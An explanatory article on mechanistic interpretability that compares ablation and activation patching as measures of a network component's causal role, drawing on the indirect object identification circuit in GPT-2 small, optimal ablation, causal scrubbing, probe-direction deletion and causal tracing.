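# Ablation and activation transplantation: do they measure the same causal role in a neural network?

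## Intervening on a network, and what "causal role" can mean

Ablation and activation transplantation are experimental methods in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. In an ablation, a researcher replaces the activity of one part of the network with a value meant to remove that part's contribution, then measures how the network's behaviour changes. In a transplantation, the replacement is activity recorded while the same network processed a different input. Researchers usually call transplantation activation patching or an interchange intervention.

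Researchers report both kinds of result as the part's causal importance, yet the results often disagree. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), for example, applied both methods to the attention heads of TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Among the heads numbered 2 in each layer, ablating the one in layer 0 did the most damage, while transplanting activations into the one in layer 6 restored the most. The results differ on which of these heads matters most, but neither is necessarily wrong.

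### What a component reads and writes

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and one MLP, a block of simple units called neurons. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms of the residual stream, a running sum of vectors at each token position. Much later work has adopted this description. Each component reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back. Components never overwrite the stream, but one may add a vector that cancels what an earlier one wrote. The stream itself computes nothing, so Elhage and colleagues think of it as a communication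 channel between layers.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head's attention pattern determines which earlier tokens it takes information from, and a separate pair of matrices determines what it copies and how it writes the copy into the stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ turns the stream at the final token into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores fix the probabilities of the next token. Since the final stream is a sum, so are the logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them as

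$$\text{logits} = \Big(x + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m\Big)\, W_U ,$$

where $x$ is the token's initial vector and each $h$ and $m$ is what one head or one MLP wrote. (Real models also rescale the stream just before this step, which complicates the sum a little.)

Each component's term in this formula covers only its direct contribution to the output, so it doesn't fully measure the component's importance. The component's vector also enters the input of later layers, and a head in layer 5 may matter only because a head in layer 9 uses its output. To measure these indirect effects, a researcher has to change the component's output and recompute everything downstream.

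A component's output is its activation, the value it takes on a particular input. This is a vector for a head at one position and a single number for a neuron. Unlike the network's weights, activations vary from prompt to prompt. "Component" here means any part that a researcher can alter separately, including a direction in activation space. Such a part may not be a natural unit, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that heads and neurons often don't map cleanly onto functional roles.

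A researcher can pause a run with a few lines of code by attaching a "hook", a function that the software calls whenever the computation reaches a chosen module. The hook can save the module's output or replace it, in which case the run continues with the new value. Tools such as the one in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) let people do this to large open-weight models on remote machines.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, formalize the operation by treating the network as a deterministic causal model, in which a mechanism computes each variable from other variables, and an intervention replaces one mechanism with a constant. They also point out that a researcher can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, unlike in a brain or an economy. Measurement noise is therefore unlikely to explain a disagreement between ablation and transplantation. Implementation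 errors are still possible. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) mentions hooks in the wrong place, which ablate the wrong quantity.

### The running example

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, handles a task they call indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

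Wang and colleagues scored the model by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means the model gives "Mary" the higher probability. The average over 100,000 prompts was 3.56. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of their logit difference, so at that value "Mary" is about 35 times as likely as "John". The logit difference doesn't measure how likely the model is to produce either name, because anything that raises both logits equally cancels out.

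The prompt above, which elicits the behaviour, is the clean prompt. A corrupted version, "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", keeps the sentence structure but removes what the task depends on, since no name occurs twice and neither Mary nor John appears. Researchers still score this run by Mary minus John, to test whether a transplant can restore the answer "Mary". Another option is to change only the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice of corrupted prompt determines what an experiment can find, because a transplant detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. When all the names are replaced, these include every component relevant to the task. When only the repeated name changes, they include components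 that track which person is the indirect object, but not those that merely register that some name occurs twice.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups, which appear here roughly in the order in which information flows:

- Previous-token heads write, at the word after the first "John", that the word before it was "John".
- Duplicate-token heads work at the second "John", attend back to the first, and write that the name has occurred before and where.
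- Induction heads produce the same signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads wrote to find the word after the first "John".
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the last word of the prompt, where it lowers the name movers' attention to John.
- Name movers attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.
- Negative name movers attend to the same names but write against them, which lowers Mary's logit.
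- Backup name movers do not normally move the right name to the output, but take on that work when someone ablates the name movers.

GPT-2 small is much smaller than current models, but people keep using it because they know this circuit so well. In autumn 2026, He, Wu and colleagues, in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, and Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested their methods on it. The particular heads in the circuit are specific to that model, though. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ran the same search on IOI and three other tasks in three models of about a billion parameters. The procedure carried over between models, but it picked out different circuits.

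### One ablation and one transplantation

Head 9.9 is one of the three name movers (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero). To ablate it, a researcher runs the clean prompt through layers 0 to 8 as usual. In layer 9, at the last word, a hook replaces the head's output vector with another, for example the head's average output over many sentences of the Alice, Bob and Charlie kind. The choice of replacement matters and has its own literature. The other heads of layer 9 run in parallel, so the change doesn't affect them. The MLP of layer 9 and everything in layers 10 and 11 compute from the altered stream. The researcher then compares the final logit difference with that of the untouched run.

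A transplantation takes two runs. The researcher first runs the clean prompt, the donor, and saves the output of head 9.9 at the last word. They then run the corrupted prompt, the receiver, through the same network, and the hook replaces the head's output at the last word with the saved vector. Layers 10 and 11 now receive the head's signal for "Mary" in a residual stream otherwise computed from a prompt about Alice, Bob and Charlie. The researcher measures how far the logit difference has moved from its corrupted value towards its clean one. This is called denoising. Noising is the reverse, where the researcher puts the corrupted activation into the clean run.

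Both experiments intervene on the same component and measure the result on the same scale, but they differ in the vector the researcher inserts and in the state of the rest of the network.

### Four meanings of "causal role"

People who say that a head has a causal role in IOI may have any of four claims in mind.

They may mean that the behaviour needs the head, so that removing it stops the model from favouring Mary. Ablation looks like the natural test of this, but papers don't always reserve the word "necessity" for ablation. *HydraHead* (2026) transplants corrupted activations into a clean run and describes the resulting drop as the head's "causal necessity".

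Or they may mean that the head's state is enough to produce the behaviour in a given setting, which is what denoising tests. The result depends on the setting because the receiving run supplies everything that the transplant does not. A head whose output restores the answer "Mary" in one corrupted run may fail to do so in another. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that what suffices to restore a behaviour and what is necessary to maintain it are usually not complements, and that neither implies the other.

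A more specific claim is that the head carries particular content, which a researcher can move from one run to another. Wang and colleagues tested whether the induction and duplicate-token heads send later heads the name that occurred twice or the position of its first occurrence. Interfering with the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference. Transplanting the induction and duplicate-token heads' outputs from sentences with an altered position signal had at least 88% of that effect, while transplanting them from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8%. The content that matters is therefore mainly position. Ablating the same heads could not have shown this, because it removes both signals together.

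Decoding information from an activation is not enough to show that it carries content in this sense. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a variable may be readable from a network's internal state without playing any part in the behaviour. Repairing an ablation is not enough either. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) distinguishes repair, which restores a prompt's own activations after an ablation, from transfer, which moves activations to another prompt in the hope that the requested computation comes with them. As the title indicates, a head can pass the repair test and fail the transfer test.

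The last claim is that the head does a certain job within an organised system. The philosopher Robert Cummins gave the classic account of such claims in *Functional Analysis* (1975). He explains a capacity of a whole system by breaking it down into simpler capacities of the parts, together with the way they are organised. On an assembly line, each worker's function is whatever that worker does that helps explain how the line makes its product. In general, the function of a part $x$ in a system $s$ is to do $\varphi$, relative to an analysis of some capacity of $s$, if $x$ can do $\varphi$ in $s$ and the analysis adequately explains that capacity partly by appeal to this fact. For example, when we want to explain how blood carries oxygen and food around the body, the heart's function is to pump, and the noise it also makes has no place in the explanation.

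On this account, a part's job is relative to the capacity being analyzed, so one part may have several jobs. Induction heads, for example, got their name from continuing repeated text, but Wang and colleagues found that in IOI their output serves as a pointer to a position. A part can also have a job without being necessary. Cummins's example is the left kidney, whose function is to remove waste from the blood even though, in a healthy person, the right kidney could manage alone. Likewise, a head may have a job even if ablating it does no visible damage. This is a real possibility in the IOI circuit, which has eight backup name movers.

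The claims about need, sufficiency and content are all about what would happen if someone changed the network in a specified way. They fit interventionism, the philosophical view that causal relations are a matter of what would change under manipulation, which Millière and Buckner (2024) summarise in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. A claim about a component's job is a claim about the best explanation of the whole, and a single intervention seldom settles it. Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance from causal role because the same effect may fit several accounts of what a component does. They advise stating the supposed operation and deriving what else should change and what should stay the same. For example, if the S-inhibition heads' job is to steer the name movers away from John, then disturbing their signal should shift the name movers' attention back to John, and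 Wang and colleagues observed this shift.

### What hangs on the question

Whether ablation and transplantation measure the same causal role depends on what "role" means. If it means necessity, sufficiency or transferable content, they measure the same role only if these properties occur together, which they need not. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives, for an idealised network, that different quantities govern the two methods and that neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions. If "role" means the job a component does, the question is harder, because conflicting results might come from two mechanisms or from one mechanism disturbed in different ways.

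The answer matters wherever people act on such measurements. According to Ahmad and colleagues, researchers use ablations to infer what a component contributes when they search for circuits, attribute behaviour to parts of a model, and check whether a model has unlearned something. Auditors of AI systems look inside because good behaviour does not reveal how a model produces it. Ahmad and colleagues found that two training runs of one language model reached 99% and 97% accuracy on the same task, but one carried the answer in a single head and the other in five. They also audited claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of 223. By "circuit" they mean the smallest set of heads whose transplanted activations make the model give the donor's answer often enough, so they certified that those heads carry the answer. An auditor who plans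 to switch a behaviour off by removing the same heads is assuming that the model needs them, and would have to test that separately.

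## Ablation: what is removed, and what is put in its place

The word "ablation" comes from medicine, where a surgeon can remove tissue without replacing it. In a network, some value always takes the place of what was removed, because the later layers are fixed functions of whatever the residual stream contains. Leaving a head's output out of the sum has the same effect as adding a vector of zeros, which the later layers process like any other value.

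A thermostat poses the same problem. If someone unplugs the thermometer and the wire then reads 0°C, the thermostat turns the heating on, as it would if the room were at 0°C. Someone could instead feed it the year's average temperature, or the reading from some other day. Each test would give a different result and answer a different question about what the thermometer contributed.

Ablating a component has two effects, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the particular prompt. Spoofing is the effect of the replacement value, which may carry information of its own. This value may lead the model to treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with information from other components, so that later layers receive a combination they never received in training.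 People who ablate a component usually want to measure deletion, but the change in behaviour reflects both effects.

### Four replacement values

Write $a(x)$ for the component's activation on prompt $x$, and $M(x, a)$ for the model's output on $x$ when a researcher sets the component to $a$. An ordinary run is then $M(x, a(x))$. Let $X'$ be a prompt drawn at random, without regard to $x$, from the set of prompts under study. The four common ablations are

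$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}\quad & M(x,\, 0)\\
\text{mean:}\quad & M(x,\, \mathbb{E}[a(X')])\\
\text{resample:}\quad & M(x,\, a(X'))\\
\text{optimal:}\quad & M(x,\, a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X, a),\, M(X, a(X))\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original model's. The optimal constant $a^*$ is the value that minimizes this loss when used on every prompt.

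In all four cases the new value is independent of the current prompt, which Li and Janson call total ablation. An activation from a matched prompt is not independent of it. The sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie shares most of its words with the one about Mary and John, so its activations still carry some information about the original. Li and Janson call this replacement counterfactual ablation, and it is the same operation as noising. Resample ablation is also a transplantation, from a donor picked at random. The two methods therefore overlap, and some differences between "ablation" and "transplantation" results come from using different replacement values.

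### A head that looks vital and idle

Suppose a head in a made-up network writes a single number $a$, and the network's logit difference is

$$\max(0,\; a + 2 - 8).$$

Another component supplies the 2, and the 8 is a threshold that a later neuron acquired in training. On four prompts the head outputs 9.8, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.2. The logit differences are 3.8, 3.9, 4.1 and 4.2, which average 4.0.

Under zero ablation the sum is $0 + 2 - 8 = -6$, so the logit difference is 0 on every prompt and the head looks essential. Under mean ablation the head outputs 10 and the logit difference is 4.0 on every prompt. This leaves the average unchanged and shifts no prompt by more than 0.2, so the head appears to do almost nothing. Resampling changes no prompt by more than 0.4, and the changes average to zero. If the loss is the squared change in logit difference, the optimal constant is also 10.

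Both results are correct. The logit difference is above zero only if the head supplies more than 6 units, and it supplies about 10. But the head's output hardly depends on the prompt, so deleting the head and lowering the threshold by 10 would change almost nothing.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, give the general form of this split. They write a head's output as

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x),$$

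where $\mu$ is its average over prompts and $\delta(x)$ is its deviation from that average on prompt $x$. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. In the example $\mu$ is 10 and $\delta$ is never larger than 0.2. Whether the head is important depends on whether $\mu$ counts as part of its role. For someone who wants to know what the head works out from the prompt, it doesn't. For someone who wants to know what the rest of the network relies on, it does.

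Something similar seems to happen in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. One experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on it, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a mixture of many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. One feature was active when a word or phrase occurred for the second time. To find out which attention head in layer 12 drove it, the experimenter ablated the heads one by one and recorded the change in the feature's activity:

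| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the feature's main source under zero ablation, but under mean ablation none of these heads supports the feature, and the largest effect is an increase when head 2 is ablated. One explanation is that head 3's average output supports the feature while its variation from prompt to prompt contributes little. Another is that an output of exactly zero disrupts the later computation. These figures can't distinguish the two. The evidence is also limited, since it comes from one layer of one model on artificial sequences, with no resample ablation for comparison. The methods don't always disagree, since ablating head 6 reduced a different feature by about 30% under both.

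### Zero and mean

Zero ablation has the advantage of needing no reference set of prompts. It is also the right test for someone who intends to delete the head, perhaps to make the model smaller, because the finished model will run with zero in its place. In some networks, zero is also close to a neutral value. Li and Janson point to dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero, so the later layers learn to work with components missing. They add that dropout encourages components to duplicate one another's work, which makes the network harder to analyze. In a model trained without dropout, the later layers may never have received a zero from a given head.

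Park and colleagues studied attention heads that become active after a model has trained on reasoning, and tested them on competition mathematics. They chose zero ablation because these problems vary so much in length, subject and stage of reasoning that there is no obvious set of prompts to average over. They tried mean ablation in a pilot on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Ablating five reasoning heads lowered the score on one set of problems from about 60 to about 50, but ablating five heads from the original model's circuit lowered it by about the same amount. They concluded that mean ablation separated the two groups of heads too weakly.

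That conclusion doesn't follow from the pilot alone, since the two groups may matter equally. In the main experiment, which used zero ablation, the score on the same problem set fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the original model's heads, so the reasoning heads mattered less. Zeroing a third group, heads from a circuit for trivia questions, reduced the score on all four benchmarks to 0. Competition mathematics is unlikely to depend that heavily on trivia, so these heads may supply a constant that everything downstream needs, like the head in the example above. A mean ablation of the same heads would help to settle this. Park and colleagues take a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is complete removal.

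Mean ablation removes the variation in a component's value and keeps the constant part, which is usually what a researcher wants. Li and Janson state that the mean is the optimal constant if the network's output is a linear function of the component's value, with coefficients independent of that value, and the loss is squared error. Real networks are far from linear, and in them the mean can be a state that no prompt produces. Suppose a head encodes the answer as 1 for Ann, 2 for Bob and 3 for Carl, and the correct answer is Ann for half the prompts and Carl for the other half. The mean is 2, so the ablated network answers "Bob". Real heads write vectors with hundreds of entries, so the mean is unlikely to match another answer this exactly, but the mean of several meaningful vectors may still carry a meaning for the later layers.

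The mean also depends on which prompts are averaged. Information common to all IOI prompts, such as the fact that a person's name comes next, remains in a mean over IOI prompts but largely disappears from a mean over random web text. It can also matter how token positions are grouped. Li and Janson averaged activations across 20,000 prompts, separately at each token position. Because IOI prompts differ in length, the average at the last position of the longest prompt would include only that prompt's own activation, and ablation would replace the activation with itself. They pooled the late positions to avoid this.

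### Resampling and causal scrubbing

The argument for resampling comes from causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research published in 2022 as a way to test whole explanations of a network's behaviour. An explanation that specifies what each part computes also implies which changes should not affect the behaviour. The tester makes those changes by swapping in activations from other inputs, then checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

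Wang and colleagues' test of the position signal in IOI follows the same logic. If the duplicate-token heads pass on only a position, replacing their outputs with those from a sentence that has a different repeated name in the same place should not harm performance. If the explanation gives a component no role, any input can serve as the donor, and the test becomes a resample ablation.

For this purpose resampling has a clear advantage over a constant. The inserted values are ones that the component really produces, and they occur about as often as they do in normal use. Zero may be a value the component never takes, and a mean has none of the variation that later layers normally receive. (A natural value can still form an unnatural combination with the rest of the run.)

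When a component does matter, resampling can overestimate how much, because the inserted value carries information about a different input. Li and Janson give a minimal example. A classifier has two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. It outputs the probabilities $(1, 0)$ on $x$ and $(0, 1)$ on $x'$. Without the component's information, the best it could do is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The loss would then be $\log 2$, or about 0.69, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. But inserting the component's value from $x'$ into a run on $x$ makes the classifier certain of the wrong label, and the loss is infinite. The excess over 0.69 comes from the false information inserted, not from the information removed.

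An average logit difference can't distinguish a network given misleading information from one given no information, but KL divergence can. Suppose the classifier's logit difference is +5 when it is right and −5 when it is wrong. If the donor is equally likely to be $x$ or $x'$, resampling gives an average of 0. A classifier whose logit difference was always 0 would have the same average.

### The best constant

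Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to measure how well the model could have done on a task without a given component. They use the total ablation that does the least damage. This always replaces the component's value with a constant, because the expected loss under a random replacement is an average of the losses from the individual values, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Zero, mean and resample ablation can therefore never do less damage than the best constant. Since the best constant carries no more information about the prompt than they do, Li and Janson attribute any excess damage to spoofing. In practice, they search for the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

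The comparison of ablation methods covered all 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, ablated one at a time on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The loss was the KL divergence between the ablated model's predictions and the original model's predictions.

| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
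|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, a better constant would have avoided about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation. The ranking of the components also changes, most of all under zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation nearly matches optimal ablation for the median component, but its average loss is more than eight times that of optimal ablation, so a small number of components must account for most of the gap. These are probably the ones that carry names, since a matched donor makes them supply the wrong name.

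The proof shows that the excess doesn't come from lost information about the prompt, but it may not all be spoofing. In the made-up network above, the whole effect of zeroing the head would count as spoofing under this definition, even though the network depended on those 10 units. People who regard a constant contribution as part of a head's role will want a different word for this effect.

The same paper applies optimal ablation to circuits, which are sets of connections between components, by ablating every connection outside the circuit. With 1,000 connections kept on the IOI task, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation. Li and Janson also scored two circuits worked out by hand, one for IOI and one for Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes "The conflict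 started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-made circuit on IOI and 42% less on Greater-Than. Under the other ablations, an automatic search found smaller circuits with 70 to 85% less loss than the hand-made ones.

Li and Janson take this as support for their method. People built these circuits from a detailed understanding of the model, so if the circuits score poorly, the score probably reflects something other than their quality. This argument is reasonable, but the comparison somewhat favours optimal ablation because it fits a constant for each ablated component to the task. The score then measures the circuit together with those constants.

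The replacement value also affects the results of transplantation. To find where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, researchers first corrupt the words that name the subject. They then transplant clean activations back and see which ones restore the answer. Earlier work corrupted the words with random noise, while Li and Janson used an optimal constant. With the constant, the best group of five attention layers at the last token restored 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% for the best group with noise. The average for groups in the middle of the network, around layers 15 to 23, fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. The operation was otherwise the same, so the change in replacement value explains why the results showed more sharply where the model stores the fact.

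The main objection to optimal ablation is that it can overstate how well the network does without the component, because it measures performance with the most helpful constant in the component's place. Li and Janson concede that this constant could activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this unlikely for a complex task, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms. GPT-2 small, which has eight backup name movers, fits that argument poorly. Li and Janson also note that some components may have no neutral value. If every value a component can take conveys something definite about the input, even the best constant will pass misleading information to the later layers.

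### Is there one correct ablation?

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the whole model's performance when they ablate everything else. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reviewed how ablation methods vary and tested the effect on three known circuits: IOI, a circuit that completes Python documentation, and one that recalls which sport an athlete plays. Small, seemingly reasonable variations in method often changed the faithfulness score significantly. In a forum post of the same title, they added that under a more precise method, the IOI and documentation circuits were much less faithful than reported.

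They concluded that the correct circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone chooses an ablation, because the ablation determines what the circuit has to do. A circuit has to produce the whole behaviour if the activations outside it are set to zero, but only what differs between prompts if they are set to their means. This matters for automatic circuit discovery because researchers had been grading their algorithms by how well they recovered published circuits, as if these were the ground truth.

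One reader commented that a clear enough question does have a single correct ablation. If the question is how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, the answer is zero ablation. If it is how the circuit does in a typical case, the researcher wants the expected output $\mathbb{E}[f(x, Y)]$, where $f(x, Y)$ is the output and $Y$ is the activations outside the circuit, drawn from some distribution. On this view, a single resampled run and a mean ablation, $f(x, \mathbb{E}[Y])$, are both approximations that are easier to compute. (Mean ablation is exact if $f$ is linear in $Y$.) The reply accepted the general point and said the post had meant the same thing when it described the ablation as determining the task. But it defended the mean as more than an easy approximation, on the grounds that resampling pushes the model towards one particular wrong output. The reply to another comment agreed that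 "mean ablation" has no definite meaning until one names the dataset, and that a mean over web text should serve as well as zero for reproducing a behaviour from scratch.

The reader's principle seems right, but applying it requires a more specific question than researchers usually ask. "Does the model need this head for IOI?" could mean whether the model does better with the head than with nothing in its place, than with the head's average output, than with its output on some other prompt, or than with the best fixed substitute. As the made-up network shows, the answer can be yes for one and no for another. Two papers can therefore report different answers about a head's "necessity" under different ablations without contradicting each other.

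In one recent check, zero ablation and mean ablation gave broadly similar results. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits for six tasks in five models of about 2 to 4 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 2B. They first used zero ablation, then repeated their main experiments using each component's mean over corrupted prompts. Across 180 combinations of model, task and ablated circuit, the drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLPs, and 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits of individual neurons, depending on the search method. They also measured how much more accuracy fell when they ablated a circuit than when they ablated a random set of the same size, as a share of the model's normal accuracy. With one of their two search methods, the average for circuits of heads and MLPs was 0.56 under zero ablation and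 0.59 under mean ablation. The largest discrepancies were in the neuron circuits of two Llama models, where the figure fell from nearly 0.5 under zero ablation to below 0.4 under mean ablation.

This is compatible with the reversal in Gemma 2 2B. Li and Subramani ablated whole circuits and counted right and wrong answers. With that many parts ablated, the model may fail whichever constant replaces them. The Gemma experiment ablated one head and measured one feature, so the choice of constant is more likely to affect the result. Their check therefore supports conclusions about large circuits but doesn't show whether zero and mean ablation would rank single heads in the same order.

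### Deleting a direction without deleting the information

The component that a researcher ablates is often a direction in activation space. The usual way to find one is to train a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads some variable from the network's activations. If $\hat w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the ablation replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w .$$

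This is zero ablation along a single axis. Researchers commonly read a large drop in performance as evidence that the model needs the variable, and a small drop as evidence that it doesn't.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) checked whether the ablation removes the variable at all. Jiang used small models of several architectures that had learned to track a state through a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd (parity) or how deeply a string of brackets is nested. After deleting the direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. In one transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion. In a Mamba model, a kind of recurrent network, it went from 0.987 to 0.988 on parity.

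Ablating the direction a probe reads can leave the information in the activation. Suppose the activation is $h = (y, y)$, so the network stores the variable $y$ twice, and the probe reads the first copy. Ablation leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ perfectly from the second copy. If the rest of the network uses the first copy, performance collapses even though the information is still there. If it uses only the second, performance doesn't change, even though the network may depend on $y$ completely. A large drop in performance shows that the network depends on that direction, but neither result shows whether it depends on the information.

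For a better test, Jiang used an existing technique that deletes a probe's direction, trains a new probe, deletes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or a limit is reached. This reversed the conclusions drawn from deleting one direction, which had lost the networks at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance on parity and on a task about composing permutations. With the larger set deleted, the networks lost between 78 and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, compared with at most 3.9% when equally many random directions were deleted. Two pretrained models of 130 and 160 million parameters lost 89% and 71% on parity, compared with less than 3% for random directions.

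The random control is essential because deleting many directions does harm by itself. On the bracket task, the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions out of 128, and random deletions of that size were also very damaging. In the pretrained models, it usually reached its limit before the probes fell to chance, so the erasure was only partial, and results varied widely between training runs. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can read. In one Mamba network, deleting 23 directions brought a new probe down to 0.514 on parity, where chance is 0.5, but the network still solved the task. It may have been using the variable in a form that no linear probe can detect.

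Jiang also transplanted the clean residual stream at one position in layer 22 of the pretrained Mamba model into a corrupted run. This restored 97.5% of the difference between the clean and corrupted scores on parity, while deleting any single direction there barely lowered the score. These results are compatible because the transplantation moved all 768 dimensions of the stream and the ablation removed only one.

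## Transplantation: what is moved, and what it shows

To set up a transplantation, a researcher chooses a donor run, a receiver run, a site and a measure. The site is the component and token positions where the donor's activation replaces the receiver's. The measure is a score, such as the logit difference, that the researcher compares before and after the replacement. If $x_d$ is the donor's prompt, $x_r$ the receiver's, and $a(x_d)$ the donor's activation at the site, the network's output after the replacement is $M(x_r, a(x_d))$.

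Researchers often report the effect as a share of the difference between the two untouched runs. With $s$ for the score,

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{s(\text{receiver with transplant}) - s(\text{receiver})}{s(\text{donor}) - s(\text{receiver})}.$$

If the donor scores 3.5, the receiver −0.5, and the receiver scores 1.5 with the transplant, the transplant has restored half of the difference. The restored share can be negative or greater than 1.

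A transplant detects only what differs between the two runs, so the researcher can choose what to look for. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Transplanting activations from the same prompt in Italian shows where the model represents the prompt's language, while transplanting them from "The Louvre is in" shows where it processes the landmark. An ablation can't separate these because it disturbs everything the component contributes.

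Transplantation has four common forms:

- In a repair, the researcher damages a run, then puts back one component's own activation from an undamaged run on the same prompt.
- In a swap, the donor and receiver are matched prompts, such as the sentence about Mary and John and the one about Alice, Bob and Charlie.
- In a transfer, the donor prompt calls for one task and the receiver prompt calls for another, or for none in particular.
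- In a transplantation between checkpoints, both runs can use the same prompt, but the activation comes from a version of the network saved at a different stage of training.

A successful repair shows that the component's output mattered on that prompt. A successful transfer is stronger evidence about what information the activation carries, because later layers have to use it in a new context.

### Deleting a state or supplying one

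Noising with a matched donor is the same operation as resample ablation, so one paper may call its result "ablation" and another may call it "patching". The clearest contrast is between mean ablation, which deletes a state, and denoising, which supplies an informative one.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) gives a simple example of this contrast, in a small transformer that had learned a sub-task called copy-last. Putting the clean keys and values back into the second layer's attention restored copy-last in a corrupted run, but mean ablation of that attention left copy-last largely intact. The clean keys and values were therefore enough to restore a behaviour that the model could largely produce without that attention.

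A transplant from a carefully matched donor can also work purely as a deletion. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied how Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, learn the IOI task. Early in training, these models temporarily prefer the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The 160-million-parameter model's average logit difference fell as low as −0.753.

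Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John", in layers 3 to 5, with the stream from a sentence that had "Alice" in that position. This raised the logit difference by 0.953, while random vectors of the same length as the originals raised it by 0.920. In the fully trained model, the Alice stream lowered the logit difference by 4.123 and the random vectors lowered it by 4.126. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from losing the original state rather than from adding information about Alice. Without the random vectors, the experiment would have seemed to show the effect of that added information.

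### Causal tracing

An influential early use of transplantation was causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to find where a model recalls facts. It is a repair, and it takes three runs:

1. The model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher saves all its activations.
2. The model processes the same prompt again, but with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
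3. The researcher repeats the noisy run and puts back one clean activation, to see how much of the lost probability returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

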